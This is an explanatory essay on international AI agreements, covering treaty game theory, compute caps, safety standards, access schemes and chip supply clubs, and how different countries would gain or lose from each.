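# Who gains and who loses from international AI agreements, and whether governments will sign

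## What an AI agreement asks of governments and how a government decides

An international agreement on artificial intelligence is a set of promises between governments about how they will build, supervise, trade or share AI. Some proposals would ban companies from training the most powerful systems, while others would give poorer countries cheap access to those systems. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The companies that build these systems are overwhelmingly in the United States and China.

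No authority can make a state join an AI agreement. Inside a country, a court can hold a company to the law whether or not the company agreed to it, but no such court exists between countries. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) treats this as the essential feature of environmental treaties, and it holds for AI too. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing. According to *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998), this requires that no country can gain by staying out and no member can gain by breaking the rules.

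### What a government weighs

A state's outside option is what it expects to get if it does not join, given what the others will then do. What the others do can determine whether it joins. Suppose, for illustration, that a limit on dangerous AI is worth 10 to a mid-sized country, and that inspections and lost business would take away 3 if it joined. If the other members would keep the limit anyway, the country gets 7 inside and 10 outside, so it stays out. If the same agreement would collapse without it, the country gets 7 inside and nothing outside, so it joins.

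The country that stays out and collects its 10 is free riding, which means it benefits from the agreement without bearing its burdens. Members can persuade it to join by offering a side payment, which is money, technology, access or a concession given to a state so that it gains by joining. If they give the country 4, it has 11 inside against 10 outside. Members can also use exclusion, which means denying non-members something of value. If they refuse to sell outsiders advanced chips, and those chips are worth 5 to this country, it gets only 5 by staying out, compared with 7 by joining without a side payment.

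Side payments need not run from rich to poor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a leading state, the one with the most capable AI, that expects to win the race and so has little use for a deal between equals. The follower, a rival close enough behind to compete, could then offer concessions to bring it in. Exclusion has a catch of its own. Cutting off trade hurts the members as well, and Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that a threat deters nobody unless the countries making it would really carry it out. (If they would, and the penalty is big enough, they never have to.)

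Benefit sharing is a broader idea than the side payment. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or broader social benefits. Governments or companies can share the resources for building AI (chips, data, skilled people), access to finished systems, or the financial proceeds. For example, they could subsidise computing time for universities in a low-income country. Benefit sharing gives a government a reason to sign only if the benefits depend on signing. If a country will receive the computing time either way, the offer doesn't change what it gains or loses by signing.

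Participation means joining an agreement, and compliance means keeping its rules after joining. A government that never signs a ban on large training runs cannot violate it. A member that trains a forbidden system in a hidden data centre is participating without complying. Barrett argues that participation is the deeper problem. A state can leave a treaty by giving notice, and the worst a cheating member can do is behave as it would have behaved outside. A punishment strong enough to keep states in the treaty is therefore strong enough to deter them from cheating. That reasoning assumes that other members notice the cheating, which is less safe to assume for a training run than for a fishing fleet.

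Barrett also warns against judging a treaty's success by how many members it has. Even when every country with a stake has joined, free riding can continue because the members have agreed to do too little. A strict treaty with few members may achieve more or less than a mild one with everybody in it, depending on the problem.

Some of the factors a government weighs are hard to quantify. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) names two that may matter a great deal when governments decide whether to join: how far the leading state is ahead of the next, which the paper puts at around seven months for the United States over China, and how strongly governments believe in the danger. A government may also care about relative gains, and turn down a deal that makes it richer because the deal makes a rival richer still. It may also distrust the arrangement. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues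 (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, expect some states to hold back from a strict treaty for fear that others will cheat in secret or that international inspections will expose state secrets to adversaries.

### Four kinds of agreement

The most demanding kind of agreement limits frontier development, usually through a compute cap. Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI, and a cap limits how much of it may go into training one system. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty with a starting ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the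 same ceiling and adds compulsory approval and monitoring for anything above 10^22 FLOP. Both figures are low. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took roughly four and five times the 10^24 ceiling to train.

A member of the Scher agreement would give up more than large training runs. It would have to:

- keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility;
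- ban research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks;
- open a suspected site within 24 hours when the agreement's council calls for an inspection.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing some useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaked secrets, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. In return, each member gets everyone else's restraint, which protects it from a system that humans cannot control. It also keeps the use of today's AI. To encourage governments to join, Scher and colleagues would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They would place export controls and, where necessary, sanctions on those that stay out. Miotti offers members much less. One article commits them to work in good faith towards spreading the benefits of safe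 AI around the world, but it specifies no sum or mechanism.

Common safety standards with certification would let development continue under shared rules. Ho and colleagues sketch an organisation that would set the standards, help governments put them into national law and possibly check that they did. They compare this to civil aviation, where states refuse entry to flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes an AI version in which an international body would certify states, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

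A country that joins such a scheme gives up some control over its own regulation and lets outsiders review its regulator's work. It may also lose suppliers or customers in countries that stay out. In return, it gets access to the other members' markets, a single set of rules for its companies to follow, help with building up a regulator, and some assurance that careless development in a neighbouring country will not cause an accident that crosses the border. The value of the market access depends on which other countries join, because a certificate that only small economies recognise gives companies little new market to sell to.

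An organisation that offers access to AI and training would ask different things of the states that contribute and the states that receive. Ho and colleagues describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or build advanced systems and pass them on to countries that the market serves badly. They compare it with Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries. Contributing states would give money and technology. Receiving states would get AI that works in their languages at prices they can pay, along with the education and infrastructure to use it. They might give up nothing in return, but contributors could also attach conditions, and Ho and colleagues suggest stricter national regulation or limits on military AI as examples. The organisation would then be a way to make side payments to states that accept those conditions.

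A supply club is the least like a safety treaty. Its members trade chips, chipmaking equipment and the minerals that go into them on favourable terms, and withhold some or all of these goods from outsiders. They need not agree about the dangers of AI or promise anything about what they build with the chips. The London policy institute Chatham House describes the US-led Pax Silica as a coalition around supply-chain security and economic advantage, with no claim to shared democratic principles. A member gives up the freedom to sell to whomever it likes, which can hurt a country whose best customer is outside the club. In return, it gets a dependable source of chips or a dependable buyer for its ore. The club can put pressure on outsiders only if the important suppliers belong to it. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States had to coordinate its restrictions on AI chips for China with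 Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

A single treaty can combine these types of agreement. The Scher proposal adds an access scheme and a chip embargo to a limit, and certification with trade restrictions partly resembles a club.

### From signature to a binding treaty

Governments join a treaty in stages. Once negotiators have adopted a text, states can sign it, usually up to a fixed date. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, describes signature as a willingness "to continue the treaty-making process". According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), signing most multilateral treaties creates no positive obligations under the treaty, but even at this stage the state must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A country that signed a compute cap and then hurried to finish a giant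 training run might breach that duty, though it would not yet be under the cap.

A state consents to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, which means depositing a formal document with the treaty's keeper, often the UN Secretary-General. After signing, a government has time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs before ratifying, and there is generally no deadline. A vote in parliament is not enough, because other countries can rely on the promise only once the state has deposited the document. A state that missed the signing period can usually still accede, which has the same effect as ratifying but doesn't require signing first.

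Even then, the treaty may not bind anyone, because most treaties enter into force only after a minimum number of states have consented, a provision known as a minimum-participation clause. A second United Nations handbook, on the final clauses of treaties, gives examples ranging from two states, for a 1956 convention on slavery, to sixty, for the International Criminal Court. Negotiators set a high number to ensure broad acceptance before any state takes on the obligations. Some clauses require a minimum share of trade. The 2010 cocoa agreement, for example, could take provisional effect only with exporting countries that made up at least 80 per cent of listed exports. An AI treaty could in principle require a minimum share of the world's compute. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty names the states that must all ratify it, so any one of them can prevent it from entering into force.

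These clauses directly affect the outside option. A government that ratifies early takes little risk if it has no obligations until enough others have ratified. A government whose ratification would complete the number knows that staying out may keep the treaty from taking effect, so it is in the position of the invented country above, choosing between 7 and nothing. Miotti's draft would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, which assures an early joiner of only one partner. The required minimum also protects members only until the treaty enters into force. After that, the treaty stays in force even if members leave and the number drops below the minimum, unless the text provides otherwise. A treaty in force never applies to a state that has not consented to it.

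Many treaties also let a member withdraw after a period of notice, which is six months in Miotti's draft. A government can therefore reconsider whether it is better off inside or outside the treaty whenever circumstances change, for example if a country gains a new lead in AI.

A summit declaration requires almost none of this. Leaders sign a statement of principles that creates no legal obligation, so no parliament has to ratify it, no inspectors check compliance, and no minimum number of countries has to join. A government that later acts against its words may be embarrassed, and some governments do mind that. But that is a small burden compared with ratifying a cap on their own companies, so a long list of signatories to a declaration is weak evidence of who would ratify a treaty.

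### Four views on what would bring governments in

One view is that governments join when they benefit from membership, so an agreement must offer members extra benefits or impose losses on non-members. Another is that a shared danger is reason enough to join, because a government that believes frontier AI could kill its own citizens gains from a limit even if it gets nothing else. A third view, which Chatham House holds about present conditions, is that neither the United States nor China will accept an enforceable constraint while each is competing for the lead. A fourth is that countries that are behind in AI will and should refuse terms that leave them permanently dependent on today's leaders.

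These views differ on whether governments will act on a danger that has not yet materialised, and on whether any payment can make up for losing ground to a rival. They also differ on whether a reward for joining does more to persuade a government than a penalty for staying out, and on whether a country should give up a chance of building its own AI in exchange for access that someone else can switch off.

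## Which countries gain and lose under each kind of agreement

A country's gains or losses from an AI agreement would depend mostly on whether it already has chips, companies, money, energy, or workers whose jobs AI can do. Countries fall into roughly six groups, and some belong to more than one. India, for instance, exports services that AI can replace, but it also has engineers who could build their own models.

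### Who holds what

The United States is the leading state. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States. It also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though some of those chips are in data centres abroad. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion into AI in China, according to *US vs China*, a comparison that draws on Stanford University's AI Index. These figures exclude state funding.

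China is the nearest rival to the United States, with about 10 per cent of the compute added since 2022, including the chips it makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. That share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. China is much closer to the United States in model performance than in chips or revenue. On one public leaderboard in March 2026, the best Chinese model was 2.7 percentage points behind the best American one.

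The chip-supply states are Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). South Korea makes much of the memory used with them, and Japan and the Netherlands make machines and materials that the factories need. The AI boom has already made some of these countries much richer. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand beat the International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts for the first quarter of 2026 by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell 0.3 points short. Taiwan's statistics agency now expects growth of 13.28 per cent in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026).

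The Gulf states host data centres and can offer capital and energy. Their economies have suffered in 2026 because war closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of their oil and gas travels. The IMF expects Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3 per cent and those of Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain by more than 10 per cent, as Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports. These governments may care more about continued AI investment than they did a year ago, and they have less money of their own to bring to a deal.

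India and the Philippines represent countries that export services AI can replace, such as customer support, routine programming and back-office work. The last group is low-income countries, which buy AI or use it free and build very little. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) reports that these countries have less than 0.1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity and account for less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT use. In 2022, only one in four people in low-income countries used the internet.

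### How much each group expects to gain from AI

The best comparable projections come from *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025). The paper simulates how much AI would raise each region's output after ten years, assuming either a large or a small boost to productivity.

| Region | Output gain, large boost | Output gain, small boost |
|---|---|---|
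| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, including India and the Philippines | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

The differences come from a simple formula. Cerutti and colleagues start with an assumed productivity gain in a benchmark country and scale it for each region:

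*regional gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure, relative to the benchmark) × access*

Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI could affect strongly. The World Bank puts it at about 60 per cent in advanced economies, 40 per cent in emerging and developing ones and 26 per cent in low-income countries. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access equals 1 when a region can get AI technology freely, and the table assumes this for every region. China is well prepared, but its exposure is fairly low because so much of its economy is manufacturing.

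A Bank for International Settlements study, *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, also finds that advanced economies are likely to gain more in the short run, for similar reasons. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the percentages. Cerutti and colleagues call their results scenarios. They published them in April 2025, and based their productivity assumptions on earlier, weaker AI than companies sell today.

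### The six positions against the four agreements

The table below gives the main gain and the main loss for each position under each kind of agreement. The entries are judgements based on the figures above and the terms of the proposals. They assume that companies keep selling AI to anyone who can pay. They leave out the lower risk of catastrophe, which is the purpose of a cap and would benefit even countries outside it. Italics mark strategic effects, meaning effects on what one country can make another do, and the other effects are economic.

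| Position | Compute cap | Common standards | Access and training | Supply club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state (United States) | Gain: *its rival accepts the same ceiling*. Loss: *its lead in chips counts for less* | Gain: one set of rules for its exporters. Loss: *outsiders review how it regulates its labs* | Gain: *influence in receiving countries*. Loss: the cost of subsidies | Gain: *control over who gets chips*. Loss: sales to excluded countries |
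| Nearest rival (China) | Gain: *its shortage of chips matters less*. Loss: *the chance to overtake* | Gain: entry to certified markets. Loss: *outsiders review how it regulates its labs* | Gain: *influence, if it contributes*. Loss: customers, if American systems become the norm | Gain: a protected home market for its own chipmakers. Loss: foreign chips, memory and machines |
| Chip suppliers (Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands) | Gain: *a say in enforcement, which needs their help*. Loss: chip and equipment orders | Gain: clear rules for selling to members. Loss: sales to uncertified buyers | Gain: subsidised orders. Loss: a share of the bill | Gain: dependable buyers. Loss: sales to China |
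| Hosts of capital and energy (Gulf states) | Gain: fees for housing monitored chips. Loss: value of planned data centres | Gain: a certificate that reassures foreign customers. Loss: freedom to write looser rules | Gain: contracts to run computing for poorer countries. Loss: a share of the bill | Gain: a steady supply of chips. Loss: *freedom to deal with China* |
| Service exporters (India, Philippines) | Gain: time before AI replaces their exports. Loss: growth from stronger AI at home | Gain: entry to rich markets for certified software. Loss: compliance costs for small firms | Gain: cheaper tools for their workers. Loss: *reliance on a foreign supplier* | Gain: chips for home-grown firms. Loss: *freedom to buy from either side* |
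| Low-income users | Gain: a slower frontier, cheaper to follow. Loss: later arrival of better AI | Gain: help with building a regulator. Loss: cheap products from uncertified sellers | Gain: affordable AI in local languages. Loss: *reliance on a foreign supplier* | Gain: buyers for any minerals they mine. Loss: dearer chips if they stay out |

China could gain more than the United States from a cap on training, even though it would bind both equally, because a cap makes surplus chips less useful and the United States has the surplus. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei's share falling towards 1 per cent, the cap becomes more valuable to China each year. The argument is weaker if China expects to catch up anyway through better methods, or if it gets the chips some other way.

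Countries that export services have a reason unrelated to safety to favour a cap. The World Bank cites an experiment in which customer-support agents in the Philippines became 15 per cent more productive with AI help. This benefits their employer, but the same number of calls then needs about 13 per cent fewer agents, so employment will fall unless the country wins more business. Stronger AI could make the agents unnecessary. A cap would slow this whether or not the Philippines signed, because the systems that threaten its exports come from other countries.

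Under an access scheme, the poorest countries gain less from the AI models than better-prepared countries do, because the benefit of access depends on preparedness. A cheap subscription is worth more in Brazil or Malaysia than in a country where most people are offline. In one scenario, Cerutti and colleagues raise low-income countries' preparedness from 0.38 to 0.48, the level of the best prepared among them, which increases the productivity gain by about a quarter under their formula. For low-income countries, the electricity, phone coverage and training in such a scheme probably matter more than the models.

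The United States loses money by leading the supply club. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from a Washington technology-policy institute, models American chip firms losing all their sales in China. Firms in China, Europe, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could pick up the lost business unless US rules also stopped them. So the club's other members gain if they sell to China while American firms don't.

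Taiwan makes almost all the leading chips, so a cap that left it out would be hard to enforce. But most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and it is not in the United Nations, so it might have to join an agreement through a side arrangement.

### What a compute cap would cost three countries

Nobody knows how much AI spending Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would cancel. Epoch AI finds that frontier labs do not use most of the world's AI compute. Much of that compute would still be needed to run existing models. But investors who are funding data centres because they expect much better models might cancel more than just the training runs. It is worth estimating the effects both if the cap cancels a quarter of AI spending and if it cancels half.

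Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If that spending is distributed across countries in the same way as the chips, about $720 billion of it is in the United States, a little over 2 per cent of the country's roughly $31 trillion economy. Cancelling a quarter of the American spending would remove investment worth 0.6 per cent of GDP, and cancelling half would remove 1.2 per cent. American output would fall by less than that, because many of the cancelled orders would have gone to factories in Asia. Prothom Alo's *IMF lifts 2026 global growth forecast but flags AI, trade risks* reports a smaller IMF estimate from an earlier stage of the boom, in which technology investment added around 0.3 percentage points to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025.

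South Korea would lose some of those cancelled orders. 김 (2026), in *IMF, 韓 성장률 3.3%로 상향*, a Korean news report on the IMF's October forecast, notes that South Korea and Taiwan account for 62 per cent of net trade in AI computing hardware. The IMF expects South Korea's current-account surplus (roughly, what it earns abroad minus what it pays) to rise from 6.5 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 18.8 per cent in 2026. If AI accounted for the whole 12-point rise, which is surely too much, losing a quarter of AI orders would cost the country about 3 per cent of GDP in foreign earnings, and losing half would cost about 6 per cent. That is around five times the American share, although the two figures measure different things.

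The forecast for South Korean growth rises from 1.1 to 3.3 per cent, far less than the surplus does. Much of the windfall therefore probably comes from higher prices for chips that the factories would have made anyway. If a cap reduced demand, those prices would fall first, which suggests that incomes and tax receipts would suffer before output did.

A cap on training would affect almost no investment in the Philippines, because the country trains no frontier systems and buys few of the chips. It would affect the country through its exports. Suppose, for illustration, that outsourced services make up 8 per cent of output and that stronger AI would take a quarter of that business within ten years. The loss would be 2 per cent of output, compared with the 3.0 per cent gain that Cerutti and colleagues project for emerging Asia in their high case. (Their model does not track unemployment, so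 it may miss much of this loss.) A cap that prevented the loss while leaving today's tools in use would benefit the country. But a cap on training would not save the jobs if today's AI can already do the work.

All three countries would also give up growth that stronger AI might have brought, which is potentially their largest loss. The least optimistic of the World Bank's three scenarios adds 0.6 percentage points a year to global productivity growth, while the most ambitious adds 1.9, raising it from 0.8 to about 2.7 per cent. If a cap allowed the first and ruled out the second, growth would be 1.3 points a year lower, and after ten years world output would be about 12 per cent lower than it could have been. The World Bank calls these scenarios upper-bound exercises. In the IMF's optimistic case, which fnnews (2026) reported in January, AI adds 0.1 to 0.8 points a year to world growth.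 By Cerutti and colleagues' formula, the United States would lose more of this growth, relative to the size of its economy, than poorer countries would.

Some countries would get part of their money back, because a ceiling makes it cheaper to catch up. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40 per cent of its top speed performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a training run at the ceiling takes about 700,000 chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 to $3 an hour would cost between $1.4 million and $2.1 million. Staff, data and failed attempts would cost more, but plenty of universities could afford the final run. They couldn't do it in secret on the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, because it would take about five years.

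Better methods would get more out of the same compute. Stanford HAI points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that matches the American company xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because its training data was selected more carefully. Cerutti and colleagues see the same promise in the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built an advanced model for far less money than its competitors. Scher and colleagues' ban on research towards superintelligence could rule out some of this work, depending on what inspectors decided the ban covered.

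India would probably benefit most if catching up became cheaper, since it has the engineers but lacks the chips. South Korea's AI companies would also benefit, but a two-million-dollar training run would not make up for losing exports worth 3 per cent of GDP, so the country might want a side payment. The Philippines would benefit mostly as a customer, if more companies competed to sell it models. The United States would gain nothing from this, because it is the country the others would be catching up with.

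### Income and power can point in opposite directions

Several entries in the table combine an economic loss with a strategic gain, or the reverse. When the United States withholds chips from China, its companies lose sales but its government gains influence. When a low-income country accepts subsidised AI, its income rises, but it becomes more dependent on whoever runs the service. Dennis and colleagues point out that leading states may regard that dependence as an advantage of sharing. There is no agreed way to weigh economic effects against strategic ones, so a finance ministry and a defence ministry could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same agreement.

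The strategic gains from export controls are also less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. The government therefore gets only part of the effect it intended, even though American firms bear the full cost of the controls.

Countries on both sides of the chip trade depend on it. Epoch AI calculates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption of semiconductor supplies as the United States. But Insurance Journal (2026) reports estimates that a war over Taiwan would cut GDP in the first year by 11 per cent in China, 6.6 per cent in the United States and 23 per cent in South Korea. Those figures include damage from the war itself, so they don't measure the effect of an embargo alone. Still, they help explain why chip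 suppliers might value a club's promise of protection more than the sales they would lose by joining.

### What happens to a country that stays out

If anyone can buy AI, as assumed so far, an access scheme offers countries little reward for signing. Dennis and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that prices for advanced models are falling fast.

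Restrictions on access to AI change what countries gain or lose by joining an agreement, and no government can rule them out after the 2026 suspension of foreign access to American models. Cerutti and colleagues modelled a scenario in which limits on AI technology halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and emerging economies other than China. After ten years, these countries' output is about 1 percentage point lower on average than with free access. Suppose joining an agreement would cost India half a per cent of its output in lost trade and compliance. If AI is sold freely to members and outsiders alike, India gains no extra access by joining, so it stays out. If outsiders face these limits, joining saves India about 1 per cent of its output, so it signs. If joining cost 2 per cent, access alone would not justify it in either case.

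In the same scenario, output in China and the advanced economies barely changes, because Cerutti and colleagues assume that they keep their access. An actual embargo on China would hurt it more. But a general threat to restrict access would fall hardest on countries that train no frontier systems, whose signatures matter least for a compute cap. The threat might be more useful for getting countries to adopt common standards, because each additional market makes a certificate more valuable.

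Middle powers may have a third option besides buying freely and going without, which is to work together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep meaningful control over their technology. If they did, a threat to cut them off would be much weaker. A compute cap would make this easier, because the frontier would stop advancing while their joint systems tried to catch up.

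The leading state's prospects without a treaty are more disputed than any other country's. If chips decide the race, the United States can expect its lead over China to widen without a treaty, so it would give up a great deal by accepting a cap. If models matter more than chips, its lead is a few points on a leaderboard, and it would give up much less.

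## The view that agreements must pay their members

A government needs a reason to sign an AI treaty if it expects to win the AI race without one, or if the treaty would protect it even if it didn't sign. People who hold the first of the four views think this reason has to be material, meaning that members must get something they would lose by staying out. The argument comes from economists who study environmental treaties, above all Scott Barrett. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett asks how institutions can give countries an incentive to supply global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped provide them. A stable climate is one example, and safety from a dangerous AI system would be another.

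### Why voluntary treaties stay small

In the standard model, each country chooses how much to contribute to a shared benefit, and the members of a treaty choose together. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) describes the two tests economists use to predict membership: no member can do better by leaving, and no outsider can do better by joining. When Barrett and others first applied these tests in the early 1990s, they found that only two or three countries would typically join without extra incentives.

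An invented example with ten identical countries shows why. Suppose each unit of effort that any country puts into AI safety is worth 1 to each of them. A country's effort costs it half the square of that effort, so one unit costs 0.5 and two cost 2. A country acting alone stops at one unit, because the second would cost it another 1.5 and bring it only 1. Without a treaty, all ten stop there, and each gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If they decide together, they count the benefit to everybody, so each makes ten units of effort and gets 100 − 50 = 50.

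But a country that leaves while the other nine carry on, at nine units each, gets 81.5. That is 81 from their effort and 1 from its own, minus 0.5 for making that effort. The remaining nine have the same incentive to leave, and countries go on leaving until there are three members. Each of those gets 11.5 whether it stays or goes, which is not much better than having no treaty. Barrett found in both of his 1994 models that agreements could improve little on having no treaty when many countries share the resource.

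The result depends on what a country expects to happen after it leaves. Grabisch and colleagues describe a rival line of research which assumes that the whole agreement collapses if any member leaves. Under that assumption, a country would compare 50 with 9.5 and stay. For AI, the right assumption probably depends on who is leaving. China would have little reason to keep to a compute cap if the United States left, but nobody would change course if Portugal did, so Portugal has the stronger temptation to free ride.

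The number of countries matters too. According to the theory of repeated games, players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating if others cheat. Barrett points out that once countries can renegotiate, this threat still works between two of them but may fail among three or more, because the countries that are supposed to punish a cheat may prefer to forgive it. That is mildly encouraging for AI, since a cap depends mainly on the United States and China. Less encouragingly, Barrett also finds that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve the most, because the temptation to free ride is then large and penalties stiff enough to deter it are often not credible.

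Grabisch and colleagues also cite later work on unequal countries, in which large agreements last only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good. The AI equivalent would be a compute cap with a hundred members that had never planned to train a frontier system.

### A worked example with three states

Differences between countries also make payments possible. Suppose a compute cap would leave the leading state 4 worse off, its nearest rival 6 better off, and a third country, which only uses AI, 5 better off. Together they would gain 7, but without payments the leader would refuse and none of them would gain. If the rival pays the leader 3 and the third country pays it 2, the leader gains 1 and the other two gain 3 each, so all three prefer the cap to no cap.

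The user state may do better by staying out, however. Its gain of 5 is what remains after subtracting 2 for inspections and other burdens of membership. If the other two would keep the cap without it, it would gain the full 7 as a non-member, compared with 3 as a paying member. It will join and pay only if exclusion would reduce its gain by more than 4, for example because members would refuse to sell it chips. Even if the others asked for no money, it would join only if exclusion would reduce its gain by more than 2.

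In this case the deal can survive without the user state. The rival gains 6, so it could pay the leader 5 by itself and both would still be 1 ahead. But if the rival gained only 3, it could not cover the leader's loss of 4. The user state would know there would be no cap without its money, and would rather pay 2 and keep 3 than get nothing. So a country's willingness to pay depends partly on whether another country can afford to pay instead.

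Barrett argues that when members have to enforce a treaty themselves, side payments alone have almost no effect on what it can achieve. They help members share the gains, but each payer would still rather leave the paying to others. In his reading, the side payments in the ozone treaty turned the problem of cutting rich countries' emissions into one of getting those countries to pay poorer ones.

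He therefore pairs payment with exclusion, which gives free riders a reason to join. Payment makes exclusion easier to justify, because a country that would lose by joining, even counting the protection, is not free riding, and punishing it for staying out would be unfair. If members want to cut off a low-income country that refuses expensive inspections, they should first offer to cover the cost.

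### Who should pay whom

In the example, money goes to the leader because it does best without an agreement, but most proposals for AI would have the leader give benefits to everybody else. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI safety at home and agree not to spread dangerous capabilities. Members would share benefits that "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". Dennis and colleagues suggest making access to AI's benefits depend on compliance with safety protocols. The Frontier AI Collaborative, sketched by Ho and colleagues, would also send AI from the countries that have it to those that don't.

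Which countries should pay depends on the agreement, but generally those that gain from it should pay those it would leave worse off. A cap that binds every country may set the leader back most, so the followers should pay the leader. If the followers hold back while the leader carries on, the followers lose out and the leader should pay them. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes this second kind of agreement when it suggests that the United States could share benefits with competitors to secure its lead, and then use the lead to slow down and do more safety work.

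Payments from rich countries to poor ones can also make sense when both would benefit from an agreement but have different priorities. Princeton SPIA's *When do side payments between countries generate positive results* quotes Ethan Kapstein, who gives the example of a rich country whose voters care about the climate and a developing country whose voters care more about growth. The rich country may have to pay for the agreement it wants. Shared AI safety standards could easily follow the same pattern.

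The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is harder to explain in this way. The United States would give up its lead and also help provide other members with security and AI infrastructure. In the three-state example, the leader, already at −4, would end up even lower. The American government could still consider the agreement worthwhile, but only if it believed that the cap itself prevented a disaster.

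If China compensated the United States, it would probably do so through concessions over things it controls, such as exports of critical minerals, inspectors' access to its data centres, or the release of powerful open models, rather than in cash. Some of these would be worth more to Washington than money, though an American president might struggle to present any of them as fair compensation for giving up the lead.

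Paying members may cost the leader less than it seems. Dennis and colleagues note that sharing AI can expand the leading companies' markets and win support for the rules that leading states prefer. But ordinary sales give nobody a reason to sign, so the leader has to reward members with access or a price that it would not otherwise offer.

### What members can offer

*Sharing the AI Windfall* lists dozens of things the United States could offer, under the headings of money and resources, frontier AI, national security, and seats at the table. The table below separates compute from access to models because some countries lack one and some lack the other. The last two columns are judgements based on what each country already has.

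| Inducement | What it could include | Who would want it most | Who would want it least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Aid, a share of AI profits, electricity grids, disaster insurance | Low-income countries, and service exporters that are losing work | The United States |
| Model access | Monitored use of unreleased models, or specialised models for medicine | Middle powers with industries that can use them | China, while its own models are nearly as good |
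| Compute | Chips, or remote use of data centres | India, the Gulf states and China | Countries without reliable electricity |
| Security guarantees | Military protection, defences against missiles and bioweapons | Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | Countries that avoid alliances |
| Seats in decisions | A say in how companies test, develop and release frontier models | China and the larger middle powers | Countries with few officials to fill the seats |

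The giver can restrict most of these offers. A government could share models that are one to three generations old, limit how fast they run, monitor their use, or provide compute that can run existing models but not train new ones. Each restriction makes the offer safer for the giver and less valuable to the receiver. A country that expects the giver to cut it off in the next dispute will value access even less.

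*Sharing the AI Windfall* doubts that ordinary benefits would persuade China to stop developing the most advanced systems. It suggests that the United States might have to share power by handing over technology or decision rights that change the balance between the two countries. Benefits and power overlap, since a large enough payment that the giver cannot take back is also a source of power. The distinction still matters because user states want things the leader can easily give away, but a cap depends far more on the rival's signature, and the rival wants what the leader is most anxious to keep.

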